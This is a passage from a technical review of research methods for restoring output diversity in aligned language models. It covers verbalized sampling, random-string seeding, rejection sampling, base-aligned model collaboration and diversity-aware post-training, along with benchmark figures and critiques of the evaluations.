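Dropping the template only at test time increased variety but lowered scores by about 15 points on GSM8K and 14 on IFEval. The model trained without a template avoided that loss. It gave more varied answers than the chat version and did at least as well on all of the six benchmarks except HumanEval. Both versions learned from the same examples, so this is direct evidence that fine-tuning can keep more variety without lowering most benchmark scores.

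The evidence comes from one small model tuned only with SFT, and benchmark scores can change greatly with the prompt format. When Yun and colleagues picked a chat template at random for each prompt, the IFEval score was 53.4. The half-point difference between the first and third rows therefore means little.

Plain-text prompts also lowered the quality of the chat-trained model's open-ended answers. A reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers to each of 805 questions, and answers written with the template won more often no matter how many answers it chose from. The model trained without a template did even better.

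### Asking for several answers at once

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues keep the chat format but change the request. For example, the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. A model that favors typical replies will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but its reply to a request for a distribution should contain several different jokes. If the stated probabilities matched the base model's, a program could draw one joke according to them and reproduce the base model's variety.

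The researchers compared this prompt with a plain request for one answer and a request for five answers without probabilities. The table shows averages across models. Diversity is 100 times the average cosine distance between answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Measure | One answer | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
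| Poems | Quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories | Diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories | Quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | Diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes | Quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a list of answers with their probabilities, raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, with a small drop in quality. Asking for the list without probabilities produced 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request for all answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For an 8B Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from letting the model see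 its earlier answers, as NoveltyBench also found.

Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per request, in six lists of five, and the diversity score can hide repetition between these lists. If a model wrote the same five jokes in every list, 75 of the 435 pairs of answers would be identical and the other 360 would be different. The model would score 83% as high as one that wrote 30 equally different jokes, even though a user would see only five.

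The same problem affects the test with dice. The average KL divergence from an even distribution fell from 0.926 for single rolls to 0.058 for lists of five and 0.027 for lists with probabilities. But in Gemini 2.5 Pro's 120 lists without probabilities, four faces appeared 120 times each, a fifth appeared 117 times and the sixth appeared 3 times. Those totals would result if nearly every list contained the same five faces once each. Five real rolls are all different only about 9% of the time. The totals were more even in the lists with probabilities, but no face appeared more than 120 times, so these lists may have avoided repeats too.

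The probabilities may help more when a program uses only one answer from each list. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity, and compared the donations with those of real participants. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match. It averaged 0.390 for direct prompting, 0.287 for plain lists and 0.198 for the best version of verbalized sampling. In that version, a program randomly picked one of the suggested replies at each turn, so part of the variety came from outside the model.

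Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Some of the base model's variety comes from poor answers, so the missing third isn't necessarily a loss. Verbalized sampling also didn't reduce average accuracy on 300 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, which was 31.0% with direct prompting and 32.9% with verbalized sampling, counting only the answer the model rated most probable. This test doesn't cover mathematics or following instructions.

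### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A model may be able to describe which answers are possible, and how common each should be, but still be unable to draw one at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this with GPT-4o and ten prompts. Eight prompts called for one draw at a time, some with examples, a warning about bias or step-by-step reasoning. Their average total variation distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two called for the probabilities or a list of example draws, and their average distance was 0.03.

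That contrast exaggerates the difference in knowledge. Some of the requests stated the target probabilities, so describing them took little more than copying. A test with opinion surveys is more informative because the model had to estimate the distribution itself. For 100 survey questions, the distance from Americans' real answers was 0.22 for GPT-4o's estimate of the distribution and 0.46 for the pooled answers it gave as 100 different people. The model therefore described the variety of opinion more accurately than it reproduced it in individual answers.

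One of the eight unsuccessful prompts had the model work through a sampling algorithm. It failed because the algorithm needs a random number, and the model's choice of number was skewed. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of requests for a random integer from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of requests.

*String Seed of Thought* avoids this problem by combining many small choices. It prompts the model to write a random string and use it to select an answer. In one common method, the model adds up the characters' numerical codes, divides the sum by the number of options and uses the remainder to pick one.

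For example, the characters in "k7Qz" have the codes 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2. If 0 stands for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, the model plays scissors. For a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, the model can divide by 10 instead and answer heads for remainders 0 to 2 and tails for 3 to 9. Here the remainder is 5, so it answers tails.

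Adding characters reduces the bias. Let M be a prime number of options, n the number of characters and d the total variation distance of each character's remainder from an even spread. If the characters are independent, the distance of the final choice from an even spread is at most

½ × √(M − 1) × (2d)^n

With three options and d = 0.2, the limit is 0.018 for four characters and less than 0.0001 for ten. The formula is useful only when d is below 0.5. A language model's characters aren't fully independent, and the study also proves a limit that allows some dependence, but calculating it is more complicated than adding the codes.

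The table compares this prompt with a direct request. It shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence in thousandths, from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 693. Each result is the average of ten sets of only 100 draws, so even a proper random number generator doesn't score 0.

| Target | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, string | DeepSeek-R1, direct | DeepSeek-R1, string | Random generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
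| Coin, 50–50 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Coin, 30–70 | 117.3 | 9.6 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Three moves, equal | 60.6 | 7.1 | 106.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Three moves, 10–20–70 | 113.1 | 9.8 | 49.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Nine options, one at 36% | 290.3 | 34.2 | 138.2 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

When prompted directly for the 30–70 coin, GPT-4o got exactly the score it would get by answering tails every time. With the string, its draws came much closer to the target, and DeepSeek-R1's were nearly as good as the generator's. An algorithm in the prompt can therefore work for GPT-4o if the algorithm uses a long enough string instead of a single random number.

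The string also helped in rock-paper-scissors. The study matched a model against ten strong programs for 100 rounds each, and only the programs could see earlier moves. With the string, the model's average score was close to zero, the expected result of random play. It lost more when the prompt only told it to choose randomly, and it lost consistently when it could choose freely.

These results show that aligned models can act unpredictably without an outside source of random numbers. They don't show that the base model's even distribution survives alignment, because the string method depends on arithmetic, which post-training usually improves. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't carry out the steps. The method also fails if a model tends to begin its strings with the same character and uses only that character to choose.

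For open-ended requests, the advantage over a higher temperature was smaller. On NoveltyBench's handwritten requests, DeepSeek-R1 gave 6.19 distinct answers out of eight with the string, compared with 5.57 at temperature 1.0. Its combined score for novelty and quality was slightly lower with the string, at 5.92 compared with 6.03. The study doesn't recommend the prompt for questions with one correct answer, where it could distract the model. If a user leaves it out for those questions, the model's benchmark scores stay the same.

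### Accepting or rejecting coin flips

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, divide the work differently. Their method, verbalized rejection sampling, gives the model a proposed coin flip and asks whether to accept it. If P(x) is the target probability of a result, Q(x) its probability under the proposal and M the largest value of P(x)/Q(x), the correct probability of accepting it is

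P(x) / (M × Q(x))

Suppose the result should be 1 in 70% of cases and the proposals come from a fair coin. Then M is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The model should accept every 1, and accept a 0 with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 43%. Out of 1,000 proposals, it should accept about 500 ones and 214 zeros, so 70% of the accepted proposals are ones.

Xiao and colleagues tested the 70B Llama-Instruct on simulated coin flips with 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1. When the model produced flips directly, the share of ones missed the target by an average of 19.6 percentage points. With rejection sampling, the average error was 6.0 points. Perfectly random samples of 100 flips would miss by about 3 points. In direct sampling, the error was 25 points when the prompt stated only the probability of 1, and 12 points with the best wording that stated both probabilities. Longer reasoning didn't reliably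 help.

Part of the improvement comes from the proposed flips, which are already random. A model that always gives the more probable result misses by an average of about 25 points. A model that follows the best fixed rule for accepting or rejecting fair flips misses by about 12, without making any random decisions itself. Llama's error was half that, so its decisions must have varied in roughly the right way. The test doesn't measure benchmark performance, but it shows that an aligned model can correct its bias with some outside help, a weaker result than that of *String Seed of Thought*.

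### Combining base and aligned models

Some methods take variety directly from the base model. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first measured how much the two models differ by sampling ten answers per request from the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 8B. The base model's answers fell into 8.13 distinct groups on average and the aligned model's into 2.58, a ratio of 3.15. The aligned answers scored 7.62 on a reward model and the base answers 1.28, which Wang and colleagues describe as 5.95 times the quality. This second ratio is less meaningful than the first because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to both scores would reduce the ratio to 1.56 without changing any answer.

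BACo runs a base model and an aligned model together and switches between them as it writes. In one version, the aligned model writes function words such as "and" or "if". For other words, BACo checks the probability of the base model's most probable next token. If that probability is below a set threshold, many continuations are plausible, so the base model writes the word. Otherwise, the aligned model writes it.

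Suppose an answer so far reads "This summer, you should visit". Many destinations could follow, so the base model would probably pick the destination. The aligned model would then write most of the words that explain the choice. The program switches models only between words, since the two might split a word into tokens differently. Raising the threshold lets the base model choose more of the words and usually makes the answers more varied.

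Wang and colleagues compared BACo with other methods that need no training, including higher temperatures, reworded prompts and pooling answers from both models. They used 11 measures of diversity and two of quality, and judged each method by the combinations of diversity and quality it could reach under different settings. On open-ended tasks, the best version of BACo improved on the strongest alternatives by 21.3% in diversity and quality jointly. Human judges also supported the result. Wang and colleagues tested mathematics and checkable instructions separately, to make sure that the extra variety didn't severely reduce quality.

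BACo shows that a system can combine much of the base model's variety with much of the aligned model's quality. It can't show that the aligned model kept its own variety, because the variety comes from the base model. BACo also suggests that a few words account for much of the variety lost in alignment. The aligned model can write a good continuation after a word it would rarely have chosen.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Sumita and colleagues build a single network from the lower layers of the aligned model and the upper layers of the base model. They tested every possible split for the 7B versions of Llama 2, which has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5, which has 28. Each model generated ten responses to each of 500 inputs in translation, summarisation, storytelling and dialogue.

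As more layers came from the aligned model, the variety in content generally moved from the base model's level towards the aligned model's. Nearly all the combined models produced more varied output than the aligned model. In most settings, they also combined diversity and quality better than adjusting the temperature did.

But Sumita and colleagues measured quality only for translation and summarisation, the two tasks where variety is least useful, and measured only diversity for stories and dialogue. Some of the combined Qwen models wrote more varied stories than either original, which could mean that the stories were better or that the two halves of the network worked badly together. Every model received plain text without a chat template, which put the aligned models at a disadvantage and probably explains why the aligned Qwen did worse than its base version at both translation and summarisation.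 The quality tests also don't include standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* uses a more gradual mixture. It calculates how post-training changed each parameter of a model and adds varying amounts of that change to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average distance from the target distributions was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so the parameter change itself makes the model worse at direct sampling. A different prompt can still reduce the resulting skew.

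### Training for control

Developers can also change post-training so that it preserves variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how developers prepare alignment data, describes two methods. Diverse preference optimisation selects training pairs that favour rare but good answers. For example, ordinary DPO might prefer a polished river metaphor to an equally good but less common one, while this method can make the less common metaphor the preferred answer and the river metaphor the rejected one. Sumita and colleagues similarly describe the method as rewarding varied answers and penalising repetitive ones during DPO. Spectrum Tuning uses examples instead of pairs, training a model on many different valid outputs.

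Neither description gives benchmark results, so we can't tell from them whether such training avoids the trade-off. Wang and colleagues warn that retraining for diversity may weaken safety and helpfulness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) criticises most evaluations for testing diversity or quality alone, which makes it hard to tell how much of one a method gives up for the other.

Its own method, MoDA, uses reinforcement learning with explicit markers that select different modes of answering. A program could change the marker when a user wants another kind of answer and keep it fixed when consistency matters. *PRISM* (2026), which also aims for variety on demand, reports that its training preserves diversity during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, while a model that starts from standard SFT becomes repetitive. That diversity would help with the problem Yue and colleagues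 found, where training rarely samples a correct answer to a hard problem, but more varied attempts don't guarantee higher accuracy.

Controlling variety is a better goal than maximizing it, because the right amount depends on the task and the user. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* treats both too much and too little variety as errors. A model that should answer heads 70% of the time is equally wrong at 50% and at 90%, even though its answers are more varied at 50%.
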